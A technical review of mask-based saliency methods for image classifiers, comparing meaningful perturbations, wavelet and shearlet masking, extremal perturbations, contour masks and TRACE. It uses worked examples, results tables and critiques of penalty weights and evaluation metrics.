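Using the same weight everywhere does not make masks comparable either. Suppose a less confident network's responses are half those in the table. A weight of 4 selects a 10% region for the original network and a 5% region for the less confident one, although both respond to the regions in the same proportions. A reader who compared the masks would wrongly conclude that the less confident network relies on a smaller region.

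The third step of the argument needs a qualification. Anyone can measure the area and response of a finished mask, and if two masks are equally smooth, one that is smaller and has a higher response is better at any positive weight. But changing the weight usually produces pairs in which the larger mask has the higher response, and which one is better then depends on the weight. Reporting area and response with every mask would help, but it would not recover the 15% mask. Fong and colleagues instead fix the area in advance.

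When Fong and Vedaldi tested how well their method locates objects, they raised the area weight to 0.001, ten times the default, set the exponent to 2, and suppressed the top five classes instead of one. Those results are therefore weak evidence about the masks that the default settings produce. Bansal and colleagues found that the blur, the number of iterations and the seed also affect the masks.

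### Masks that act as adversarial inputs

A mask with a separate value for every pixel can hide regions, but it also has enough freedom to create an adversarial input. Multiplying a pixel of brightness 200 by 0.97 lowers it by 6, which is hard to see, and a full-size mask can make 50,176 such changes independently. The area penalty hardly discourages this, because dimming every pixel by 3% adds the same penalty as removing 3% of the image completely. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives an example in which a photograph looks almost unchanged after masking, but the classifier no longer recognises the tabby cat in it.

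Fong and Vedaldi show two masks with visible artefacts, both optimised against GoogLeNet. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added intricate swirls along the rim. The optimisation for that mask combined constant, noise and blur fills, with both penalty weights at a tenth of their usual values. In a photograph of a pole against the sky, the mask drew sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole. GoogLeNet no longer recognised either picture correctly, but a reader who treated the second mask as an explanation would think that the network identified the pole by a patch of empty sky.

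The sky example used a constant fill with the default penalty weights and still produced artefacts, so those weights alone do not prevent them. Blur is safer in this case because a blurred sky looks almost the same as the original. A mask that mixes the two can therefore create hardly any pattern, whereas one that mixes in a constant colour can create almost any pattern.

Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts reveal something true about a network, since they change its output. But most users want to know how the network handles ordinary photographs, where such patterns almost never occur. The low-resolution mask, the smoothness penalty and the jitter are meant to exclude the artefacts.

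They also tested whether the remaining masks depended on fine patterns. They blurred the finished masks further, applied a cut-off to turn them into plain shapes, and filled those shapes with a constant value, noise or blur in 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The response fell quickly with all three fills. Since a fine pattern would be unlikely to survive the blurring and cut-off, the masks must usually mark regions whose removal matters. These results are averages, so some individual masks could still be artefacts.

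### What smooth masks leave out

The smoothness penalty excludes some correct answers along with the artefacts. Suppose the penalties apply to the 28 by 28 mask. Completely removing one isolated cell adds 0.0001 to the area penalty and 0.04 to the smoothness penalty, because the cell differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours. Removing 100 isolated cells adds about 4 in total, but the response is a probability and can fall by at most 1, so this mask always scores worse than removing nothing. A 10 by 10 block has the same area but adds only about 0.41. The exponent of 3 also favours soft edges, because spreading a change from 0 to 1 over n equal steps divides its penalty by n².

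If a network recognises an animal by spots scattered across its coat, the search for a mask will return the coat or one part of it. Fong and Vedaldi found that their method also did not highlight very small objects, which they attribute to the area and smoothness penalties. On about 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes, the peak of the mask fell on the right object 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for simple occlusion with a blurred circle.

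Overlapping patterns are even harder to isolate. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, any smooth region that contains the strings also contains parts of the child, so the mask cannot show whether the network's output depends on the strings or the child.

### Masking edges and textures instead of pixels

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduced CartoonX, which masks an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients are the weights in a wavelet transform, which rewrites the image as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each with a position, a size and an orientation. A few large patterns can describe a plain wall, while a sharp edge takes many small ones.

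CartoonX gives each coefficient a mask value between 0 and 1 and minimises

E[ change in the network's output ] + λ · Σ m

The average is taken over random noise that replaces the removed coefficients, with a mean and spread matched to the coefficients at each scale. The objective has no smoothness penalty. Blurry areas add little to the penalty on coefficients because they need few of them, so fine detail should survive only where losing it would change the output.

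In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". The CartoonX picture looks like a man holding a baby, and Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network associates the man's pose with babies. This is plausible, but it relies on the viewer recognising a baby in a simplified picture rather than on a measurement of the network. The final picture is also greyscale and free of noise, whereas the network received pictures with colour and noise during the search. A careful user would run the network on the final picture to check that it still produces the label.

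CartoonX still has a sparsity weight, λ. Kolek and colleagues tried a range of values and concluded from example images that CartoonX was less sensitive to λ than a similar method that masks pixels. They also showed images for which the CartoonX result is unintelligible.

ShearletX, from Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, replaces wavelets with shearlets. These are elongated patterns at many angles, which describe edges more efficiently. Its objective is to maximise

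E[ f(m) ] − λ₁ · Σ m − λ₂ · Σ |kept image|

The last term adds up the brightness of the image rebuilt from the kept coefficients and removes the blurry patches that CartoonX tends to leave. In the harp image, ShearletX could keep the harp and drop most of the child.

Because these masks have no smoothness penalty, Kolek and colleagues needed another way to check for artefacts. They define one as an edge that appears in the explanation but not in the photograph, and measure it with a hallucination score:

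HS = (edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image) / (edge pixels in the image)

If the photograph has 10,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 3,000, of which 1,000 are new, the score is 0.1.

They also offer a proof that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. As the patterns get finer, the coefficients shrink slowly at an edge and very fast elsewhere. Masking multiplies them by numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot slow the fast shrinking. The proof assumes that applying the shearlet transform to the masked image returns exactly the masked coefficients. This may not be true, because shearlets describe images redundantly, with 49 coefficients for every pixel value in their implementation. The conclusion may still hold, and the experiments support it approximately.

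Even without that gap, the theorem would cover only the final explanation. During the search, noise replaces the removed coefficients, and noise can contain new edges. The hallucination score also does not penalise an explanation that selects existing edges so that they form a new object. When a network misclassified a photograph of hangers as a crab, ShearletX produced an explanation that resembled a crab. ShearletX may have found what caused the mistake, or it may have assembled a crab from lines that the network did not originally combine, and the hallucination score could be zero in either case.

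Kolek and colleagues compared methods on 500 ImageNet photographs using ResNet-18. Pixel masks without a smoothness constraint had extremely high hallucination scores, while smooth masks with a fixed area of 20% had scores close to zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks but far below the unconstrained ones.

ShearletX also did better than the smooth masks on a conciseness-preciseness score, which divides the share of the class probability retained by the share of image information retained. This score also has a trade-off problem. If we treat the responses in the earlier example as shares of the original probability, and area as information, the four masks would score 10, 8, 5.5 and 4.5. The 5% mask would score highest even though it loses half of the response. ShearletX also has an advantage on this score because its penalties directly reduce two of the three kinds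 of information that Kolek and colleagues count.

Its masks appear to separate fine details that smooth masks cannot, although the pictures are clearer evidence of this than the score. But it took 54 seconds per image in Kolek and colleagues' timing test, compared with 12 for a smooth mask. It also still has two penalty weights, which they set to 1 and 2, and they say other combinations work for users who want more or less detail.

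### Networks trained to predict masks

Searching separately for each image is slow, and Dabkowski and Gal argue that it also overfits, because a mask needs to work on only one picture. They trained a second network to predict masks from images. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one photograph is then less useful, since the same predictor has to produce good masks for 250,000 training images. Its objective is to minimise

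λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · AV(M) − log f(M) + λ₃ · f(1 − M)^λ₄

TV is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and AV is the average mask value. f(M) is the class probability when the network receives only the region in the mask, and f(1 − M) is the probability when that region is removed. The objective combines the preservation and deletion games. With λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3, a remaining probability of 0.01 still adds 1.26 to the objective, which strongly pushes the predictor to remove the last traces of the object.

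Two further measures make shortcuts harder. Dabkowski and Gal change the fill at random during training, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. In 30% of cases, they also request a class that is not in the picture and penalise any area in the mask. Without this, the predictor marked the main object whatever class was requested.

The trained predictor handles more than 100 images per second, but its penalty weights are even harder to interpret than those of meaningful perturbations. Dabkowski and Gal give λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.001. Since AV is at most 1, keeping the entire image would add only 0.001 to the objective, and under the printed formula, a mask that does this would usually be close to the best solution. Their masks are much smaller, so the code probably scales the terms differently. Anyone who copied the weights without the code could end up with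 a different method.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, compared many versions of this approach on ResNet-50. For each objective, they tried random combinations of learning rate, area weight and smoothness weight, and kept the combination with the lowest localisation error. The best versions combined keeping and removing, rewarding a correct prediction from the region the mask kept and an uncertain one from everything else.

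Two of their results show how loosely this kind of tuning controls the area. When the removal goal was an uncertain prediction, the average mask value was 35.5% and the localisation error was 35.7%. When the goal was a low probability for the correct class, the average mask value was 11.6%, so the masks kept about a third as much of the image, but the error was only slightly higher, at 38.0%.

Choosing weights by localisation error also biases the masks towards the object, because the error is low when a mask agrees with a box that a person drew around it. Users often ask whether a classifier uses the object or its surroundings, and masks tuned this way are poor evidence that it uses the object.

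Localisation error fell further, from 35.7% to 33.4%, when Phang and colleagues continued to train the classifier on masked images alongside the predictor. They point out that these masks identify regions that could be useful to any classifier of this kind, and may not explain a particular one. Retraining a network to handle missing patches has the same problem.

### Five terms with equal weights

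Weighted objectives are still in use. SEAMS, from 2026, has one penalty weight. A more complicated example is the method that Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) describe in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. They train a mask generator and a ResNet-18 classifier together, with noise as the fill, and add up five terms:

- the classification error on the masked image
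- the classification error on the full image
- a sparsity penalty, which pushes the mask values towards a chosen distribution with most values near 0 or 1
- a total-variation penalty for smoothness
- a consistency penalty on the difference between the classifier's internal representations of the two images.

All five terms have the same weight, so their relative influence depends on their formulas. The smoothness term, for instance, is an average over neighbouring pixels. For a sharp-edged square half as wide as the image, it is about 0.065 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.009 at 224 by 224. The smoothness penalty for the same shape is therefore about seven times smaller in the larger image.

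The balance between all five terms determines how much the mask keeps, not the sparsity target alone. The target distribution averages 0.29, but the masks averaged about 0.5 on 500 ImageNet photographs. On ultrasound scans, the black background already satisfied much of the sparsity target, and the masks often kept the central part of the scan instead of picking out a small feature.

Formby and colleagues tested the terms by removing one at a time and retraining on CIFAR-100.

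| Version | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, masked image | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 73.81% | 67.19% | 61.06 |
| No sparsity | 74.92% | 74.92% | 27.35 |
| No smoothness | 74.60% | 67.33% | 58.88 |
| No consistency | 72.98% | 65.26% | 59.16 |
| No masked classification | 72.63% | 61.26% | 58.61 |

Sparsity is essential, because without it the masks were almost uniformly white and explained nothing. The case for smoothness is weaker. Only the insertion score was better with it, and both accuracies were slightly higher without it, although the 0.14-point gap on masked images is too small to mean much. Formby and colleagues nonetheless write that smoothness improves both prediction and the masks.

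The experiment shows what happens when a weight changes from 1 to 0, but not when it changes from 1 to 0.5 or 2. Those adjustments are the ones that matter for the 2019 criticism, because two users who both include a smoothness term can still disagree about its weight.

The claim that the masked region is sufficient is also uncertain, because the outline of the mask could carry information about the hidden parts of the photograph. The generator receives the whole photograph before it draws the mask, and it trains together with the classifier. If the generator drew slightly different outlines for two classes, the classifier could learn to tell them apart by the outline, even if the visible pixels were not enough.

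Formby and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties suit distinct objects better than textures or diffuse patterns. Fong and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty introduced the same bias towards compact regions in 2017.

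## Extremal perturbations, the best mask of a fixed area

Fong and colleagues' method lets the user choose the mask's area instead of setting a penalty weight and accepting whatever size results. The search compares only masks of that area, so the network's response is the only quantity it has to maximise.

Let M be a set of smooth masks and a a fraction of the image. The best mask of area a is

m_a = argmax f(m), over all masks in M with area a

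where f(m) is the response when blur covers everything outside the mask. The user also picks a target response t, such as the response to the untouched photograph or a fixed share of it. The extremal perturbation is the best mask at the smallest area that reaches the target:

a* = min { a : f(m_a) ≥ t }

In the earlier example, the best responses at areas of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% were 0.50, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.90. A target response of 0.81 selects the 15% mask, which no penalty weight could find. Fixing the area also makes networks easier to compare. If a less confident network gives half the response to every mask, and the target is the same share of each network's response to the full photograph, both searches return the same region. With a penalty weight of 4, the more confident network's region was twice the size of the other's.

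The result still depends on the choice of target, since 0.80 selects the 10% mask and 0.81 selects the 15% mask. But the target is in the same units as the response, so its meaning is clear. Reporting the best response at every area avoids the choice.

The same constraint works for the deletion game and for the hybrid of the two games. Most of the experiments use the preservation game.

### Turning the area into a loss

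Gradient descent needs mask values that can vary between 0 and 1, and it needs a smooth measure of how far the mask is from the chosen area. Counting the values close to 1 would require a further setting for "close". Fong and colleagues sort the values instead:

1. List the mask values from lowest to highest.
2. Write a reference list r_a of the same length, in which a share 1 − a of the entries are zeros and the rest are ones.
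3. Add up the squared differences between the two lists. The total is the area loss R_a(m).

For four pixels and an area of 50%, the reference list is 0, 0, 1, 1.

| Mask | Sorted values | Squared differences | Area loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.09, 0.16, 0.16, 0.09 | 0.5 |
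| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The third mask has the right total, so a penalty on the total would not penalize it. The area loss does, because every pixel is partly removed. The loss is zero for any mask that completely keeps two of the four pixels and completely removes the others, whichever two they are.

Each pixel receives the gradient for its position in the sorted list. In the second mask, a step of gradient descent on the loss raises the pixels at 0.9 and 0.6 and lowers those at 0.2 and 0.1. The loss therefore reinforces the existing order, and a pixel at 0.2 can overtake one at 0.6 only if the gain in the response outweighs this effect. This is one way the search could settle on a good mask and miss the best one.

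The search maximises f(m) − λ · R_a(m), which reintroduces a weight, λ. Fong and colleagues set λ as large as is numerically feasible, so the mask has almost exactly the chosen area and λ should have little effect on which mask is selected. This answers the original complaint well, because raising an ordinary area penalty keeps shrinking the mask, whereas any large λ here pushes the mask towards the same area.

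This reply is incomplete, because a smooth mask can never bring the loss to zero. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, point out that mask values must pass through intermediate levels at the edge of a region. The remaining loss grows with the length of that edge, which biases the search toward compact masks. They present this as a benefit, but it means that λ also controls the strength of this bias.

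A rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose a mask keeps 20% of a 224 by 224 image, and its values fall evenly from 1 to 0 across an edge 20 pixels wide. If the mask is one disc, the average squared difference is about 0.012. Four separate discs with the same total area have twice as much edge, which raises the average to about 0.024. In the released implementation, Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, λ multiplies this average and grows from 300 to about 4,900. The penalty for the four discs would therefore exceed the penalty for the single disc by 3.5 units of class score at the start and 58 at the end. For comparison, in the one example whose scores Fong and colleagues plot, the plot's scale ends at 35.

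In practice, the paper's masks pick out several separate objects. Gradient descent changes a mask gradually, so it may not merge two pieces late in the search even if a merged mask would score better. The paper reports no results for other values of the weight λ, so it is unclear how often λ changes the selected region.

### Smooth edges and graded blur

Blurring a mask is the obvious way to make it smooth, but ordinary blurring averages each value with its neighbours, so a fully kept pixel ends up partly removed. Fong and colleagues use max-convolution instead. It computes the final mask m from an auxiliary mask m̄ and a kernel k, a function that falls with distance:

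m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Suppose the auxiliary mask is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the kernel is 1 at its centre, 0.5 one step away and 0 beyond. Ordinary blurring gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. Max-convolution gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, which is equally wide but keeps the middle pixel at 1.

A lemma states two properties of the final mask. If k(0) = 1, the mask is never lower than the auxiliary mask and never higher than 1, so fully kept pixels stay fully kept. If the kernel's slope is at most K, the final mask's slope is also at most K.

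The first property holds because v = u is one of the candidates for the maximum. For the second, suppose m is higher at u than at u′, and let v be the location that gives the maximum at u. This v is also a candidate at u′, so m(u′) is at least k(u′ − v) · m̄(v). The difference between m(u) and m(u′) is therefore at most k(u − v) − k(u′ − v), and the kernel's slope limits that quantity.

An exact maximum passes the gradient to only one location, which slows learning. The search therefore uses an average weighted heavily towards the largest value. For the values 1 and 0.9, this average is 0.988 instead of 1 at the published setting, so the lemma holds only approximately for the computed masks.

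In Facebook's code, a 224 by 224 image has a 32 by 32 auxiliary mask. A single value of 1 in that mask keeps a disc 21 pixels across, with a soft border around it. So the method, much like the smoothness penalty it replaces, cannot isolate a thin line or a small spot at full sharpness.

The mask also sets the blur width at each pixel to σ_max · (1 − m(u)). To save time, the program makes eight copies of the image, with blur widths from 0 to 20 pixels, and interpolates between them. A mask value of 0.5 mixes the copies with widths of 8.6 and 11.4. At the same mask value, mixing the original with one heavily blurred copy would leave every fine edge visible at half its contrast.

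### The masks for VGG16

Fong and colleagues ran the preservation game on ImageNet photographs with VGG16, with mask areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Each search started from a mask that kept the whole image and ran for 1,600 steps. The target was the class score on the original photograph.

At 5% of the image area, the masks showed a banjo's fretboard and an elephant's tusk, and at 20% they covered more of the object. A distinctive part, such as a dog's nose, was usually enough to reach the target. Keeping about 15% of a porcupine photograph gave a higher score than keeping all of it, so some of the rest must have lowered the score for "porcupine".

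The class score here is the raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, so a mask can reach the target even if the predicted label changes. For example, the original image might score 12 for "porcupine" and 9 for "hedgehog", while the masked image scores 12 and 14, which changes the label to "hedgehog". Facebook's code includes an alternative that maximises the gap between the chosen class and its strongest rival, which would avoid this problem.

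The new masks look more stable than the 2017 masks from meaningful perturbations. Fong and colleagues found that the older masks always formed one connected piece, and that some were speckled or missed the object completely. But the older masks came from GoogLeNet and the new ones from VGG16, so the network may account for part of the difference. The new masks lost their structure when Fong and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

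Fong and colleagues also tested whether the best mask of a larger area always scores at least as high as the best mask of a smaller one. This held for every pair of tested areas below a* in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that networks usually accumulate evidence monotonically.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds. It needs two areas below a*, and an image whose extremal area is 5% or 10% has at most one. The supplementary figures give the extremal areas of 58 validation images:

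| Extremal area | Images | Pairs of areas to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 17 | 0 |
| 20% | 27 | 1 |
| 40% | 9 | 3 |
| 60% | 1 | 6 |
| 80% | 1 | 10 |

If these images are typical, about a third of the validation set passed automatically, and nearly half had only one comparison, between areas of 5% and 10%. The failure rate among images that could fail would then be about 2.4% instead of 1.55%, still low. But the result covers only the best mask at each area, and only areas below the target, so it is compatible with the porcupine and with the truck whose score rose when the back bumper disappeared.

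### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game to test whether a map points at the right object. The method produces one map for each class of object in a photograph. A map is a hit if its highest point lies inside an object of that class, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of maps that are hits.

Fong and colleagues used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC and about 50,000 from COCO, two collections with labelled objects. Contrastive excitation backprop traces activity back through the network. The last two rows come from the preprint and conference versions of the same paper.

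| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations (preprint, average of three runs) | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
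| Extremal perturbations (conference) | 88.7 | 86.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |

In both versions of the paper, extremal perturbations beat Grad-CAM with VGG16 on PASCAL VOC, by 1.4 points in the preprint, and trail it in the other three settings. The accuracy of extremal perturbations with ResNet-50 on VOC differs by 2.6 points between the versions, so small gaps in this table are weak evidence that one method is better. Grad-CAM also needs only one backward pass, while extremal perturbations need hundreds or thousands of steps.

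The pointing game measures agreement with object labels, not faithfulness to the network, so a correct map for the classifier that detected wolves by the snow would highlight the snow and count as a miss. Another weakness is that always pointing at the centre, which ignores both the photograph and the network, scores almost 70% on VOC (first row).

Extremal masks also had to be adapted for the pointing game, because a nearly binary mask has no single highest point. Fong and colleagues summed the masks for areas of 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% on VOC, and for 1.8%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% on COCO, where objects are smaller. They then blurred the sum with a width of 9% of the image's shorter side. These areas reflect the typical size of the labelled objects, which a user who wants to know what a network relies on cannot assume in advance.

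### Does no smaller mask do as well?

Fong and colleagues say that an extremal perturbation describes a family of masks, because no smaller mask reaches the target. This is true by definition. Any smooth mask of area b, where b is smaller than a*, has a response no higher than that of m_b, the best mask of that area, and m_b does not reach the target, because otherwise a* would be at most b.

In practice, the argument has three gaps. First, it covers only smooth masks, and a mask made of small dots might reach the target with far less area. Second, it requires the best mask at each area, but gradient descent finds only a mask that small changes do not improve. Third, it requires checking every smaller area, but the experiments try only six areas, so if the smallest sufficient area is 11%, the method reports 20%.

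Search errors can only make the reported region too large. The program runs the network on the mask it reports, so it can confirm that this mask reaches the target. But when it finds no such mask at 10%, it can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it. Suppose the target score is 10 and the best 10% mask would score 11, but the search finds one that scores only 9. The method moves on to 20% and reports a region twice as large as necessary.

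The reported area is therefore an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area, which is useful but weaker than the claim. A finer grid of areas would tighten this limit. Starting the search from different masks would help reveal when it fails, but Facebook's code always starts from the same mask. A search cannot prove that no smaller area is sufficient.

### The settings that remain

According to the abstract, the method removes "all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". This is fair for the weights that traded response against area and smoothness, apart from the doubts about λ, but the method as a whole still has many settings. The paper omits several of them, and the code uses different values from the paper for others.

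| Setting | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | Six, from 5% to 80% | 10% by default |
| Steps | 1,600 | 800 |
| Constraint weight λ | 300, doubled twice | 300, multiplied by 1.0035 at each step |
| Area loss | Sum of squared differences | Average of squared differences |
| Strongest blur | Not stated | 20 pixels |
| Spacing of the auxiliary mask | Not stated | 7 pixels |
| Kernel | exp(max(0, z − 1)² / 4) | exp(−2 · max(0, z − 0.5)²) |
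| Sharpness of the smooth maximum (1/T) | About 20 | 20 |
| Learning rate | Not stated | 0.01 |

In the kernel, z is the distance from the centre divided by the kernel's size, which is 21 pixels in the code. The paper's formula lacks a minus sign, so the kernel would grow with distance instead of decaying as the text says. The difference in the area loss matters more, because for a 224 by 224 image the same λ is 50,176 times stronger with a sum than with an average. A λ of 300 is therefore hard to interpret without the code.

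Some of these settings, such as the number of blurred copies, probably matter little. Blur strength is more worrying, since Bansal and colleagues found that it affected the masks from meaningful perturbations. Fong and colleagues report no such test for extremal perturbations. A weaker blur leaves more evidence outside the mask, so a smaller mask may reach the target even if what the network uses hasn't changed.

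Fixing the mask's area is an improvement, though a narrower one than the abstract suggests. Readers can understand "10% of the image", whereas they couldn't interpret a penalty weight of 0.0001. A published mask should still be accompanied by the blur, the kernel and the target used to produce it.

### Channels instead of pixels

The area loss also works inside a network. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of values from its own set of filters. Fong and colleagues gave each of the 528 channels in one layer of GoogLeNet a mask value and searched for the smallest set of channels that preserves the class score. Channels have no spatial order, so the mask needs no smoothing.

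One channel was enough for a parking meter and a honeycomb, while a skunk needed 80. To show what the selected channels respond to, Fong and colleagues generated an image that strongly activates them. They also averaged the masks over all images of a class to find that class's most important channel.

When the method selects a single channel, the other 527 may still matter. Setting them to zero removes any evidence against the class, and the target again excludes the scores of other classes. Activations with almost every channel at zero are also unlike anything the later layers received in training.

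### One contour instead of a grid

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, object that masks with many independent values can break into fragments or exploit adversarial patterns. Their method draws a single closed curve around a movable centre. The distance from the centre to the curve in each direction θ is a base radius plus a sum of waves:

r(θ) = r₀ + Σ w_k · e^(ikθ)

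with the sum running from 1 to K, and only the real part of each wave counting. With five waves, the whole mask takes 13 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a 32 by 32 grid. The region is always in one piece, and a straight line from the centre to any point in it stays inside.

The method plays the hybrid game with the network's internal representation instead of a class score. The kept region should produce a representation similar to that of the full image, and the remainder should not. But the objective again includes a weighted area penalty and a smoothness penalty. The area weight adjusts automatically:

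λ_a = min(5, 1 / (1 − c))

where c is the similarity between the representations of the kept region and the full image. The weight is 1 when c is 0, 2 when c is 0.5, and 5 from 0.8 upwards. This spares the user some tuning, but the cap of 5 is as arbitrary as any fixed weight. Karimzadeh and colleagues call the balance a user preference. They also offer a version with a target area, which is closer to the 2019 method.

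They compared the contours with extremal perturbations, which they call Smooth Mask, on 100 photographs each from ImageNet and COCO. The table gives the relevance mass, the share of a map's total attribution that lies inside the labelled object, with 95% confidence intervals. DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels.

| Photographs and network | Extremal perturbations | Extremal Contours |
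|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.806 (0.738 to 0.874) | 0.779 (0.706 to 0.852) |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 (0.683 to 0.833) | 0.814 (0.745 to 0.883) |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.514 (0.443 to 0.585) | 0.602 (0.537 to 0.666) |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 (0.469 to 0.608) | 0.652 (0.586 to 0.718) |

The contours do better in three of the four settings, but the intervals overlap in all four. As in the pointing game, maps do better on this measure when they agree with an outline drawn by a person, which gives a compact curve a natural advantage.

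The reported faithfulness results are inconsistent. Karimzadeh and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between attribution and the drop in the prediction. For DINO on ImageNet, their main table gives 0.045 for the contours and −0.052 for extremal perturbations. Their appendix, which should give the same results with intervals, gives −0.033 for the contours and 0.010 for extremal perturbations, and both intervals include zero. These results therefore don't reliably support the abstract's claim of positive faithfulness for DINO.

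The contours have a more convincing advantage in robustness. From nine starting positions on one image, the search always ended on the same object. However, they restrict the mask's shape more. A single contour cannot have a hole or follow a deeply curved object, and even several contours capture elongated objects badly. The method was also slower, at 8.6 seconds per image compared with 6.1.

### A fixed number of regions

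Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, keep the idea of a best mask at a fixed size but drop both the soft mask and the gradient. They divide the image into about 64 superpixels and look for the best set of exactly k. For k = 8, there are about 4.4 billion sets. Their method, TRACE, samples a few of them:

1. Give every superpixel the same weight.
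2. Draw 32 random sets of k superpixels, favouring those with higher weights, and run the network on each.
3. Take the seven sets with the highest response, and raise the weights of the superpixels that appear in them often.
4. Repeat until there have been five rounds, and return the best set seen.

This takes at most 160 runs of the network and works for black-box models. The sets always have exactly k members, so the method needs no area loss. It has no target response, and the user must choose k in advance. Gu and colleagues say that the result is "not a certified global optimum". If one set in 200 were at least 80% as good as the best, 160 random draws would include at least one such set 55% of the time. They estimate 88% for TRACE, but only by assuming how much each round improves the odds.

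They tested TRACE mainly as a starting point for a greedy search, which ranks all the superpixels by repeatedly adding the one that raises the response most. The figures below are insertion scores for 100 photographs and a CLIP vision transformer, a network trained to match images with text. Their other method, CoPAIR, starts from the best single group or pair of groups of neighbouring superpixels.

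| Start of the greedy search | Insertion score |
|---|---|
| Nothing selected | 0.839 |
| Random set (three seeds) | 0.825 to 0.827 |
| Soft mask, cut to a set (three rules) | 0.812 to 0.821 |
| CoPAIR | 0.865 |
| TRACE | 0.872 |

Starting from an optimised soft mask gave worse results than starting from a random set. This appears to count against methods like extremal perturbations, but Gu and colleagues did not test those directly. Their soft masks used a different objective and were optimised for only 25 steps, compared with 1,600 in the 2019 experiments. Insertion scores also favour greedy search, which adds superpixels in the order that raises the response fastest.

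TRACE masks also did well with models that answer questions about pictures. On questions about whether an object is present, showing the model only ten superpixels corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. But if the model wrongly reports an object, hiding most of the picture may be enough to change its answer to "no". Gu and colleagues give no results for random masks on this task, so it is hard to judge how much the search contributed.

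Their most relevant finding for extremal perturbations is that masks of different sizes overlap only moderately. On average, 43% of the four leading superpixels in a six-superpixel mask also appeared in the mask found for k = 4. Chance would give about 6%, so the agreement is real, but the random search may account for some of the disagreement.

Fong and colleagues say that enlarging the area reveals the image in order of decreasing importance. This requires each mask to contain the previous one, which their definition doesn't guarantee. Suppose region A alone gives a response of 0.6, while B and C alone give 0.3 each. A with either of the others gives 0.65, but B and C together give 0.9. The best single region is A, but the best pair leaves it out, so the two masks do not rank the regions.

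## What averaged scores estimate

An extremal perturbation is defined independently of the search that finds it. LIME and RISE scores are harder to interpret because they average over thousands of random masks, and critics often complain that such averages lack a clear theoretical basis. One way to test this complaint is to work out what each score approaches as the number of masks grows without limit. The method measures this limit, and any difference between the limit and a computed score is sampling noise.

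### The limits of RISE and LIME

The limit of RISE is part of its definition: the average response over all masks that keep a given pixel. For LIME, finding the limit took a proof. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, studied the default software, which differs slightly from the method Ribeiro and colleagues described. It keeps each superpixel with probability one half, fills removed superpixels with their own average colour, and draws 1,000 altered images. Each image gets the weight

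π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²) )

where t is the share of superpixels removed and ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default.

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the fitted coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of images grows. The general formula is complicated, but with a very large bandwidth all images count equally, and the coefficient of superpixel j becomes

β_j = 2 · ( E[f | j kept] − E[f] )

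Since masks keep each superpixel half the time, this is the average response with the superpixel minus the average response without it.

The first term in the brackets is the RISE score. With the same masks and fill, LIME with a large bandwidth therefore subtracts the overall average from the RISE score and doubles the result. Both methods then rank the regions identically. For the bird photograph where either the head or the wing is enough, the average is 0.7, so RISE's scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.4, 0.4 and 0 in LIME. This may be why Pihlgren and Främling found that the attribution formula mattered less than the segmentation. When published LIME and RISE maps rank regions differently, the causes must be the masks, the fill, LIME's weights or sampling noise.

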